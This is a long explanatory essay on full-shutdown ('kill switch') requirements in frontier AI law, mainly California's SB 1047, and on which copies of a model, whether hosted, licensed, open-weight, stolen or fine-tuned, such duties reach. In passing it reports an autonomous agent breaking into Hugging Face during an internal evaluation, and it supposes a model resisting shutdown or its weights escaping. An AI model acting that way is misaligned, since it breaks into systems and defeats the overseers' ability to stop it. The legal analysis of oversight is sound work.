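# Full-shutdown requirements in frontier AI law and the copies they reach

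## What a shutdown requirement is and why copies are the difficulty

A full-shutdown requirement is a legal duty on the developer of a very capable AI model to be able to stop that model. Newspapers and some legislators call it a "kill switch". The best-known version appeared in California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have applied to "covered models", mainly those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million.

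A shutdown requirement asks for an off switch on an AI model, like the one most dangerous machinery has. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, argued in a statement in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down when it malfunctions or slips out of human control. A model is harder to shut down than a turbine, which stands in one place, because a model is a file that people can copy.

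### Weights, hosting and copies

A current AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with more or less random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs are good. The California Legislature similarly defined a weight as a number that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". The program that feeds text through these numbers is short by comparison, and much of it is standard. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can therefore run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

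The file is very expensive to make but very cheap to copy. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under two hours. Running the model still requires a server with several specialised chips, but far less hardware than training it did.

The number and location of a model's copies depend mostly on how the developer offers it to users. Users reach a hosted model over a network, through a website, an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on machines run by the developer or its cloud company. A busy service loads the same weights onto many servers at once, and more copies sit in storage, in backups and with the teams that test the model. The developer can still refuse incoming requests, end the process on each server and tell its cloud company to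 do the same. The hard part is keeping an accurate list of everywhere the model is running, which is tedious but feasible.

Cutting off customers does not necessarily stop the model, because the developer's own staff and test systems may keep running it. A copy that no customer has ever used can still do damage. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts open AI models. Roll Call reported that the agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model OpenAI had not yet released, and that the incident began during one of OpenAI's internal evaluations. Closing only the public service would not have stopped the agent.

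The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. From then on, the model runs on hardware that the developer does not own and often cannot identify. The developer can take down the download page or change the licence, but neither affects copies already downloaded, and the developer has no way to send those copies a stop signal. Shipping the weights with a program that needs permission from the developer's server to start would not help much, because anyone who has the weights can run them with a different program.

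A company that has never published a model can still end up with copies it is unable to stop. A developer may license a model to a bank or a ministry that insists on running it in its own data centre, and whether the developer can stop that copy depends on the contract and the technical access that came with it. Weights can also get out against the developer's will. The California Legislature listed theft, inadvertent release and "escape of the model weights" among the safety incidents a developer would have had to report.

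Fine-tuning complicates things further. It means training an existing model on additional data, which changes its weights. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes so that it handles medical shorthand better. Fine-tuning usually costs a small fraction of what the original training did, and it can also remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. California's legislators evidently had this in mind, because their definition of a "post-training modification" included the removal of safeguards against hazardous misuse.

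A fine-tuned copy of a model is harder to recognise during a shutdown than an exact copy. Investigators can identify an exact copy of a file by its hash, a short string computed from its contents, but changing even one weight changes the hash. People who have never dealt with the original developer can also copy the fine-tuned version and fine-tune it again. At some point it makes more sense to treat the result as a new model with a new developer, and a legislature has to say where that point is.

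How easily a developer can shut down a copy depends on who controls the hardware and the file, not on whether the copy has been modified. Many developers fine-tune hosted models for customers and keep the resulting weights on their own servers, where they can stop the modified model as easily as the original. An unmodified open-weight copy on a stranger's machine is far harder to stop than a heavily modified one in the developer's data centre.

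Stopping one copy of a model leaves the others running, because no copy controls the others or needs contact with them. If the developer of an open-weight model shuts down its own service, every downloaded copy still works as before, and some of the service's users will presumably move to those copies.

### Three duties that share a name

People use "kill switch" for at least three legal requirements, and much of the argument over such laws comes from confusing them.

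The most basic requirement is that the developer have the means to stop the model, whether or not it ever uses them. SB 1047 required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training began. Compliance with such a requirement is comparatively easy to check outside an emergency, because an auditor can ask for a drill, time it and look for anything that kept running. The bill also provided for yearly outside audits of compliance from 2026. But a company can pass every drill and still fail to shut the model down in an emergency.

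A developer can shut down a model in this sense without deleting it. SB 1047 used the phrase "cessation of operation", so a developer could have stopped running a model, kept the file and started it again later. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) goes further and would require a company to preserve the weights when it receives a shutdown order. It does so for good reason, since investigators will want to examine the model and some shutdowns will turn out to be false alarms. But keeping the weights also means that the shutdown lasts only until someone decides to run the model again.

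A legislature can go further and impose a duty to use the capability under stated conditions, which someone must write in advance. SB 1047 left that to the developer, whose safety and security protocol (the written plan that the bill required) had to describe when it would enact a full shutdown. The developer also had to make sure that its people carried out the plan as written. One advantage of this approach is that the developer knows its own system best and can name specific technical warning signs. The drawback is that a company that earns money from a model decides when it must shut the model down, and it could choose conditions so narrow that they never apply. Legislators who write the conditions themselves avoid that problem, but they know less about the system and take much longer to correct a mistake.

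The last option is a duty to obey an official who orders a shutdown. The federal bill would create this duty and give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to issue the order. SB 1047 seems to have had no direct equivalent. It let the state's Attorney General bring a civil action, so an outside order to stop a model would presumably have had to come through a court. The main advantage of giving an official this power is that she has no revenue at stake. But she depends heavily on what the company reports and may be wrong, and a future official might use the power against a company for reasons that have little to do with safety. The power to order a shutdown therefore raises questions about appeals and judicial review that a duty merely to be capable of one does not.

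A government may have the power to order a restriction that a company cannot apply precisely, as happened in June 2026. The Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The controls, which did not involve a shutdown statute, restricted access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic said that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. As a result, according to Roll Call, every user lost access until the department lifted the controls later that month, a much wider stoppage than officials had asked for.

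None of the three duties solves the problem of copies. A developer cannot shut down a copy on a stranger's computer, and neither its own written plan nor an official's order changes that. Legislators therefore have to choose which copies the duty covers. If it covers every copy, a developer that publishes its weights can no longer comply, so the requirement effectively bans open-weight release of any model subject to it. If it covers only the copies a developer controls, every developer can comply, but the law leaves out the copies that are hardest to stop. SB 1047 ended up with the second version, after objections from open-source developers.

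There is no general way to take back an open-weight model after release, so the decision that matters is whether to release it. The California Legislature addressed that decision in a separate rule, which barred a developer from making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. For open-weight models, a rule like this provides most of the protection, even in a law that also has a shutdown clause.

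### SB 1047 from introduction to veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists ten amended versions between 20 March and 22 August, five in each house. The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed a considerably altered text on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 30 to 9. (Wiener's office gave the Assembly vote as 49 to 15 in its press release that day, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*; one member switching sides after the count would explain the difference.) The bill went to Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He objected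 that a law aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The legislature did not override the veto.

### The law at the end of 2026

SB 1047 never took effect. The state laws that followed rely mainly on published safety plans and incident reports, and impose no general duty to be able to switch a model off. The European Union's AI Act borrows two powers from product law: withdrawal, which stops further supply, and recall, which seeks the return or disabling of what a company has already supplied. Congress has not agreed on any general framework for AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, and at the end of November it was still in the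 House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. If it isn't, the bill lapses and must be reintroduced. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on the oversight of advanced AI, could also limit state regulation. As introduced, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including incident reporting. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published an outline of a version that would let more protective state laws stand, but the matching bill text had not appeared by the end of the month.

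Because the law is so unsettled, readers will keep seeing new proposals under the same popular name. Three questions are worth asking about each one.

1. Who must be able to stop the model? It may be the developer that trained it, the company that offers it to customers, or the cloud company whose machines it runs on.
2. Which copies must stop? The answer often hangs on a single word such as "controlled", and on whether fine-tuned copies count.
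3. Who decides that the time has come? If it is the developer, look for who wrote the conditions. If it is an official, look for who can overrule her, and whether the model stays off in the meantime.

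## What SB 1047 required of a developer

SB 1047 states the shutdown duty in only two sentences, both in section 22603. How much they would have required of a developer depends on the surrounding provisions. A developer would have worked through those in a fairly fixed order, starting with whether the bill applied to its model.

### Which models the bill covered

To be covered by the final text of SB 1047, a model had to exceed both main thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing. The developer had to estimate the cost of computing alone, without salaries or data, using average cloud prices at the start of training. A company with its own data centres therefore could not avoid the cost threshold by citing low internal costs.

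Which of the two conditions sets the threshold depends on the price of computing. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, so the two conditions coincide. Above that price, the threshold is 10^26 operations. Below it, the threshold is however many operations $100 million buys, which at fifty cents per 10^18 operations is 2 × 10^26. Computing usually gets cheaper, so the real threshold would probably have gradually risen.

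From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to revise the number of operations every year, but it could not change the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, acknowledged that if models trained with 10^26 operations proved dangerous after their cost had dropped below $100 million, bringing them back under regulation might take a new law. The committee also estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that number of operations, so the bill was aimed at models that did not exist yet.

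Heavy fine-tuning could also produce a covered model. If a company fine-tuned an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, the result counted as a new covered model. The company became its developer, with its own duty to be able to shut it down. Below that level a fine-tuner owed nothing. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, added that nobody would inherit the computing that earlier fine-tuners had spent on the same model. (Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.)

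The committee had doubts about the fine-tuning threshold. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. OpenAI said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or 65 million times fewer. Someone else could therefore change a model's behaviour noticeably with far less fine-tuning than it would take for the law to treat the model as theirs. The original developer still had to take reasonable care over the risks from modified versions, but its shutdown duty covered only the copies it controlled.

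Government bodies that trained their own models had no duties under the bill, because it defined a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation. A private developer's duties did not apply where they would "strictly conflict" with its contract with a federal body. A military contract that required uninterrupted service might have created such a conflict.

### Before training began

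SB 1047 required a developer to have the shutdown capability before training started. This makes sense because a full shutdown included stopping the training run, and a model may behave dangerously before it is finished. But the deadline also meant that a developer had to know in advance how large the run would be. A developer that planned to stop just short of 10^26 operations and then continued past that threshold would have been in breach, because the deadline had already passed, and the bill's text has no procedure for correcting this.

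Section 22603(a)(2) required the developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly", but the bill did not define the word. So the developer would have decided whether its target was ten minutes or two days, and whether someone with the authority to act had to be on call at night. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August text, makes clear that the bill did not prescribe a method either.

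Leaving the speed of a shutdown open had some merit, because a time limit that suited one system would suit another badly, and any limit would soon be out of date. But a developer could not have been sure that it complied, and the Attorney General might have ended up arguing about the meaning of "promptly" only after a slow shutdown had let something go wrong.

The Government Operations Agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue guidance on the duties in section 22603, and it could have reduced the uncertainty about "promptly" by suggesting a time limit for each kind of system. But developers only had to "consider" this guidance. The California Legislature's draft of 5 June was stricter, requiring developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included government guidance and industry best practice. That draft would have let an agency give "promptly" a binding meaning and change it later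 without a new statute. A legislature that wants a flexible but enforceable time limit could reasonably use it as a model.

The safety and security protocol, including its shutdown conditions, had to be detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full one on request. Under the June draft, the protocol had to describe the conditions that "would require the execution of a full shutdown". Under the final text, it had to describe those in which a developer "would enact" one. The final wording sounds more like a prediction of what the developer would do than a rule, but the difference may not have mattered much, because the developer also had to carry out the protocol as written.

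The developer could change its shutdown conditions, though. The protocol had to include a procedure for changing it, and after a material change the developer had 30 days to publish the new version and send it to the Attorney General. The developer could therefore have loosened the conditions without telling anyone outside the company for up to 30 days.

The bill partly guarded against shutdown conditions too narrow ever to apply. The protocol had to contain measures that would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". A court judging that care could compare the protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A company whose shutdown conditions were much laxer than its competitors' would have had to justify the difference, but the comparison would have been useless if every company's conditions were lax.

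The bill counted these as critical harms:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence)
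- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

In each case, a covered model or a derivative had to cause or materially enable the harm. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

These harms are so severe that a shutdown after one of them would come far too late. Sensible shutdown conditions would have to be based on warning signs, such as theft of the weights or a model that starts acting on its own outside a test. The bill let the developer choose the warning signs.

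The developer also had to designate senior personnel to make sure employees and contractors followed the protocol. The bill did not require any of them to have the authority to stop the model, but the outside auditor had to assess their "designation and empowerment". A company that gave the job to someone with no power would therefore have risked a bad report.

### What a court could order

Section 22603 gave no official the power to order a shutdown, so the developer would have decided whether its own shutdown conditions had been met. An Attorney General who disagreed would have had to show a court that the developer had violated the act.

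The Attorney General's easiest case would have been against a developer that kept a model running after its own shutdown conditions were met, because that broke the duty to follow the protocol. If the conditions had not been met, the Attorney General could have used section 22603(c), which barred using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An order to obey that rule would in effect have required the developer to switch the model off.

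But that rule did not apply while the developer used the model only for training or reasonable evaluation. A model can do damage at that stage too, as in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. For a model in testing, the Attorney General would have had to rely on another duty, such as the general duty to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks.

The June draft expressly allowed a court to order the full shutdown of a covered model and the deletion of its weights. Calvin noted that the August amendments removed both remedies. The amendments kept injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", which seems broad enough to include a shutdown order. The governor vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide whether it was.

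Calvin described the bar for an injunction as "high but reachable", because California courts grant one only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The bar may be lower for the state itself. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), Chief Justice Bird considered what a government body must show to get a preliminary injunction under an ordinance that expressly provides for injunctions, as section 22606 of SB 1047 does. According to the law firm Severson, the government need only show a reasonable probability of winning its case. The court then presumes that the violation harms the public more than the injunction would harm the defendant.

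To overcome that presumption, the defendant must show that it will suffer grave or irreparable harm. A company that earned most of its income from one model could probably do so. According to Severson, the presumption also covers orders that require a defendant to act, although courts examine orders that change the status quo more closely. Switching off a model with millions of users would be a considerable change, so even with the presumption favoring the state, a judge would probably have wanted good evidence of danger before ordering it.

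### During a shutdown and afterwards

The second of the two shutdown sentences required a developer enacting a full shutdown to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure meant systems whose loss would seriously weaken security, public health, safety or the economy in California. The June draft did not include this requirement.

Suppose an electricity company uses a hosted model to balance its grid. If the model stops without warning, the operators may not be able to take over quickly enough, and a shutdown meant to prevent a disaster could cause a blackout. If the developer waits for them, a model that may be dangerous stays connected to the grid for longer. The bill required the developer to consider these risks but did not say how to weigh them. In practice, that means finding out beforehand which customers depend on the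 model and how long they need to switch to something else.

The sentence also mentions the risk from shutting down "particular covered model derivatives", which suggests that the developer should consider each customer's version separately. The developer might have stopped most copies at once and given the electricity company's copy another hour. Leaving that copy running indefinitely would not have counted as a full shutdown, because the definition covered every derivative under the developer's control. It is unclear how "promptly" and "as appropriate" fit together in such a case, and the bill should have said whether a developer could shut down in stages.

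The developer had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident, such as the theft of the weights or a model acting other than at a user's request in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. Such an incident would often have been the reason for a shutdown, but the developer did not have to report the shutdown itself. The bill had no special rule for restarting a model, so the developer could restart it without permission once it no longer posed an unreasonable risk.

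The bill required the developer to review the protocol every year in light of the model's capabilities and industry practice, and to change it if necessary. It also required a yearly outside audit. The auditor would list any failures to comply, and the developer had to publish a redacted version of the report and send a copy to the Attorney General. The auditor could have reported a missing or broken shutdown capability before anyone needed it, although the bill did not expressly require testing it.

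While the model remained in commercial or public use, the chief technology officer or someone more senior also had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The statement had to describe how the signer had checked compliance and assess the risk that the protocol would not be enough even if everyone followed it. The first was due within 30 days of the model's release or of its first use for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. Until the bill was amended in August, a false statement would have been perjury. Calvin said that after the amendments the ordinary law on submitting false documents to a public agency would apply instead.

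### Penalties

For a first violation, Section 22606 capped the largest civil penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model. The cap rose to 30 percent for any later violation. For a model trained on $150 million of computing at market prices, the caps would be $15 million and $45 million.

A court could have imposed this penalty only for a violation in 2026 or later that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A company that trained a covered model with no shutdown capability would normally have paid no such penalty if its violation caused no such harm or threat. The Attorney General could still have asked for an injunction requiring the company to build the capability, because injunctions did not depend on harm.

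The June draft had these two remedies the other way round:

| Remedy | Draft of 5 June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty based on computing cost | No harm needed, but not available for violations before 2026 | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
| Injunction | Only for harm or an imminent threat | Available for any violation |
| Order for a full shutdown | On the list of remedies | Not on the list, but possibly within "any other relief" |

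The final arrangement is better for a shutdown duty in one respect, because ordering a developer to install a missing shutdown switch does more good than fining it for not having one. But it is a weaker deterrent, because a developer could have put off the expense until the Attorney General noticed, and paid little for the delay if it caused no harm.

The size of the penalty would not have worried the largest developers much either. Even $45 million is only 9 percent of the $500 million in damage that could count as a critical harm. Changes to the formula had also lowered the possible penalties. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March version based its percentages on the total non-labour cost of developing the model, which would include things like data. After a disaster, though, the penalty might have been a small part of what a developer owed,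 because the Attorney General could also sue for damages, including punitive damages, and the bill set no maximum for those.

### The exemption in the early drafts

In the bill's first months, a developer could avoid the shutdown duty by finding its own model harmless. The March version called this finding a "positive safety determination" and required the developer to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. This meant roughly an ability to help cause one of the catastrophes that the final text calls critical harms. The developer also had to allow a margin for safety and for later modifications. An April draft, in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed the finding a "limited duty exemption". By 5 June, the developer only had to provide "reasonable assurance",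 which the draft expressly distinguished from certainty.

A developer could claim a limited duty exemption before or after training. Before training, it could certify that the planned model would be no more capable than either a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or another exempt model. After training, it could test the finished model and certify the result. The shutdown duty applied only "until that covered model is the subject of a limited duty exemption", so a developer whose model passed these tests could then have removed the shutdown capability it had built.

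Under the draft, a developer that had exempted its model before training by honest mistake would also count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. It had to stop the model even though the exemption had excused it from ensuring that it could do so.

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the exemption created a "perpetual catch-22" that would prevent anyone from training frontier models, because a developer had to train a model to test it but could not train it until it had determined that the exemption applied. That overstated the problem, because a developer without an exemption could still train its model if it first met the safety duties. The Chamber was right, however, that the draft allowed companies to certify a model's properties before the model existed.

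The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed with that part but also objected that it made little sense to exempt some large models completely, since the bill assumed that models above a certain size are inherently risky. Wiener accepted the removal of the exemption at the hearing, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. The committee then approved the bill with its amendments 8 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), and the new text appeared on 20 June.

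From then on, the bill required every developer of a covered model to have a shutdown capability before training, and no test result could end the duty. The developer of a harmless model, such as an enormous weather model that was useless for building weapons, would still have needed a shutdown capability, a protocol and an auditor. The committee thought that models trained with 10^26 operations might "end up being completely harmless", so it let the state raise the threshold for all models rather than let companies exempt their own.

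Removing the exemption was probably the right decision for the shutdown duty. A company that has spent more than $100 million on computing to train a model can usually afford a way to shut it down, and its tests may miss a dangerous ability that someone discovers a year later. Under the earlier drafts, the developer might then have had no quick way to turn the model off.

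## Which copies had to stop: three wordings compared

The definition of "full shutdown" decided which copies of a model a developer had to be able to stop, and it changed more during 2024 than the shutdown duty did. BillSponsor's record of the bill, *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), dates Wiener's own amendments to 5 June and the version with the privacy committee's amendments to 20 June. Both versions redefined the term, and a smaller correction followed later in the summer.

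### The spring text and "a person"

The 8 April version of *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model and everything copied or derived from it, on any computer or storage device in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". This included machines that someone else provided remotely by agreement, such as rented cloud servers. California marks wording in amended bills that is new since the previous version. The definition is not marked as new in the 8 April version, so it must have been in the bill by 20 March, and it stayed there until June.

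In this bill, "person" meant anybody outside government, so a full shutdown, read literally, meant stopping the model on every computer in the world that did not belong to a government. A developer needed this ability before it started training, so nobody who planned to publish a model's weights could have complied.

On a narrower reading, the "person" was whoever had to carry out the shutdown. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, had understood it that way from the start (*SB 1047 Is Weakened*). The wording gives this reading some support. Nearly every computer is in somebody's possession, so the words about custody, control and possession would have excluded almost no computers if "person" meant anyone at all. The mention of rented machines also makes sense for a developer that runs its model in someone else's data centre, but would be pointless if the definition already covered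 everyone's machines.

On the other hand, the bill defined "developer" and used the word throughout, so its drafters could have written "the developer" if they meant that. A court might have assumed they had a reason not to. The narrow reading is probably the better one, but a company about to spend $100 million on a training run would not want to rely on it.

The spring text also treated a copy as a "derivative model" no matter how much it had been changed. The term covered any modified or unmodified copy of a model, as well as any combination of the model with other software. It excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model. A published model that a company trained further with ten times the original computing power would still have been a derivative of the original.

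### The 5 June text

In the 5 June version, the California Legislature replaced "a person" with a "nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster". The nonderivative model developer is the company that trained the original model. A computing cluster is a very large group of networked machines that can be used to train AI. After this change, the shutdown requirement clearly did not cover a copy on a stranger's own computer.

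The new version also excluded from a full shutdown any model to which someone had access under a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. This describes an ordinary open-weight licence, which anyone can accept by downloading the file. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* presented the exclusion as a clarification for supporters of open-source models, who worried that only closed models could meet the shutdown duty.

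The exclusion matters for downloaded copies that run in large data centres, since copies on strangers' computers were already left out. Suppose a start-up downloads a model's open weights and runs them on servers rented from a big cloud company. A cluster operator has custody of those servers, so without the exclusion a full shutdown would have included that copy. The original developer would arguably have needed a way to stop the copy, despite having no dealings with either company.

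But the exclusion removed "a covered model" from the definition, when the drafters presumably meant a copy of one. A developer that published its weights could have argued that the whole model was now excluded, including the copies on its own servers. The developer of a hosted model might have made a similar argument, since most people who use a chatbot accept standard terms without negotiating. A court would probably have rejected both arguments, but the drafters could have avoided the problem by using the bill's existing definition of an "open-source artificial intelligence model" and excluding copies of such models that other people run.

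Read literally, the definition also covered a stolen copy if the thief ran it on a large rented cluster. This was an odd result. The copy was on a cluster operator's machines, and the exclusion did not apply because a thief has no licence. It would have been more sensible to make the developer responsible for its own machines and each cluster operator responsible for its own, but the definition did not separate the two.

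Under the 5 June version, a fine-tuned model also stopped counting as a derivative if the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the computing power that went into the original training. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The bill required the original developer to give fine-tuners the information they needed to tell whether they had passed the limit, since it depended on how much computing the developer had used.

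How much the 5 June version changed the shutdown duty depends on what "a person" had meant. thezvi considered the new definition a clarification, which is right on the narrow reading. On the literal reading, the new definition removed most of the world's copies from the duty. The 25 percent limit changed the duty on either reading.

### "Controlled by a developer"

The 5 June definition lasted two weeks. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusion was "unnecessarily difficult to interpret", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the whole definition. From 20 June, a full shutdown meant stopping "any of the following": the training of a covered model, a covered model, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The phrase about control was new to the bill, and at first it applied only to derivatives.

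The committee wanted to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control. It also wanted to let a developer build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs the model, rather than the model itself. It assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not "contain an immutable kill switch".

One of the two mistakes in the 20 June wording was the word "any". A developer that halted a training run, one of the three things on the list, could have claimed a full shutdown while its public service kept operating.

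The other mistake was to put no limit on the words "a covered model". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so those words seem to have been meant for the original. But a copied file is identical to the original, so an opponent of the bill could have argued that a downloaded copy was itself the covered model, and that the developer had to be able to stop it wherever it was.

The final text corrects both mistakes. It defines a full shutdown as stopping "all of the following", and it applies "controlled by a developer" to the covered model as well as to its derivatives. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) compares the bill sent to the governor with the 22 August version, and the definition is the same in both. The correction therefore came in the version of 3 July, 19 August or 22 August.

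The definition seems more likely to have been corrected in August than in July, though the evidence is thin. A summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory applies the phrase only to derivatives. It was written before the August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill, but it may be based on the June version. Calvin's overview of the August amendments does not mention the definition, perhaps because the correction was too small to list.

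The final text simplified the 5 June version and also changed the test from who held the computer, as in the earlier definitions, to who controls the copy. The same company usually does both, but a developer may be able to remotely stop a copy on a customer's computer, or may rent one of its own servers to a customer who alone decides what runs there. For open weights, the final text mostly confirmed what the 5 June text had already settled, but it made a real difference to copies that a developer shares with a business partner.

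The final definition also drops the earlier mention of storage devices, which could have made a careful lawyer wonder whether a full shutdown required wiping backups. A file on a backup disk is not running, so a developer has nothing to stop there.

### What "controlled" could mean

The bill did not define "controlled". On the most obvious reading, a developer controls the copies it is able to stop. That would make the duty circular, because developers would have to be able to stop only the copies they could already stop. A company that had built no shutdown mechanism would control no copies and so would comply. The duty would also no longer cover a model that had started to resist being switched off, which is when the duty would matter most.

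A court would therefore have needed a meaning that does not depend on the ability to stop the copy. It could have asked who operates the machines, or who has the right to decide whether the model runs. Both tests work well for a developer's own data centre, where they give the same answer.

In other cases, both tests would have given developers an incentive to give up their power to stop a copy. If a developer's contract with a bank included a right to suspend the model, the shutdown duty might have covered the bank's copy. Without that right, the copy would probably have fallen outside the duty. A legislature could avoid this by requiring every negotiated licence to give the developer a right and a technical means to stop the model, which SB 1047 did not do.

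Two other provisions would have helped a court that wanted to read "controlled" broadly. California Legislature materials show that section 7 of the final bill required courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. A developer also had to be a "person", which the bill defined to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If a developer had moved its copies to a sister company, the law might have treated the two companies as one.

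The "a" in "controlled by a developer" is also imprecise. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a covered model, and a rival that trains its own covered models downloads them. The rival is a developer, so its copy is "controlled by a developer", though not by the one that trained the model. Read literally, the definition would have required the publisher to be able to stop a model in its rival's data centre. The bill's provisions on cybersecurity and incident reports refer to derivatives controlled by "the developer", and so does the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* when it explains the shutdown definition. A court would almost certainly have read the definition that way too, but a drafter who borrows it should change "a" to "the".

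### Six copies under each wording

The table shows whether a full shutdown had to include each kind of copy. "Clear" means the answer does not depend on a disputed word. Where the answer depends on the meaning of "a person", the literal reading includes the copy and the narrow reading normally leaves it out.

| Copy | Spring text | 5 June text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own servers | Yes, clear | Yes, clear | Yes, clear |
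| In a partner cloud company's data centre | Yes if the developer rents the servers; otherwise turns on "a person" | Yes if the developer rents the servers or the partner operates a computing cluster | Yes if the developer rents and runs the servers; otherwise turns on "controlled" |
| A customer's fine-tune on the developer's servers | Yes, clear | Yes, unless the fine-tuning passed the 25 percent limit | The developer controls it, but a cheap fine-tune may not be a "derivative" |
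| Installed at a customer under a negotiated licence | Turns on "a person" | Usually no; yes if the developer controls the computer or the customer operates a computing cluster | Turns on "controlled" |
| Downloaded open weights on other people's machines | Turns on "a person" | No, clear | No, clear |
| Stolen weights | Turns on "a person" | No, unless the thief uses a computing cluster | No, on any ordinary meaning of "controlled" |

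The final text does not define "controlled", but it clearly excludes copies of open weights on other people's computers. No ordinary meaning of the word would include a file that the developer cannot reach and has permitted a stranger to use. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* also states that once a developer has released the weights, it does not control the copies that other people use. The summary was not part of the law, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the same view in June, and courts often look at committee analyses when a statute is unclear.

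Copies hosted by a partner cloud company are the hardest case, and a commercially important one. If a developer rents servers from a cloud company and runs the model itself, it plainly controls the copy. But the cloud company may instead hold the weights, run the model and sell access to its own customers, while the developer receives a share of the income. The developer may then be unable to log in to the machines and would have to ask the cloud company to stop the model.

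Whether the developer controls such a copy depends on the contract. If the cloud company must stop the model within an hour of a request, a court would probably find that the developer controls the copy. If the cloud company may refuse, the developer probably does not control it. The 5 June text was simpler here because it included large cloud companies' machines whatever the contract said. The final bill gave cluster operators a separate shutdown duty.

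The same question is harder for a copy installed at a bank. If the bank runs the model on a network with no outside connection, the developer can only end the licence and hope that the bank obeys. That gives the developer little control and is unlikely to produce a prompt shutdown. If the software must renew its permission with the developer's server every day, the developer has much more control, although a day's delay might also be too long.

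Even on a literal reading, the spring text oddly left out a copy on a ministry's own computers. Under the final definition, a developer had to be able to stop any copy it controlled, whoever the customer was, except where that would strictly conflict with its contract with a federal body.

### Fine-tuned copies

The final definition of a "covered model derivative" included unmodified copies, some fine-tuned copies, copies combined with other software, and copies with modifications other than fine-tuning, such as access to new tools.

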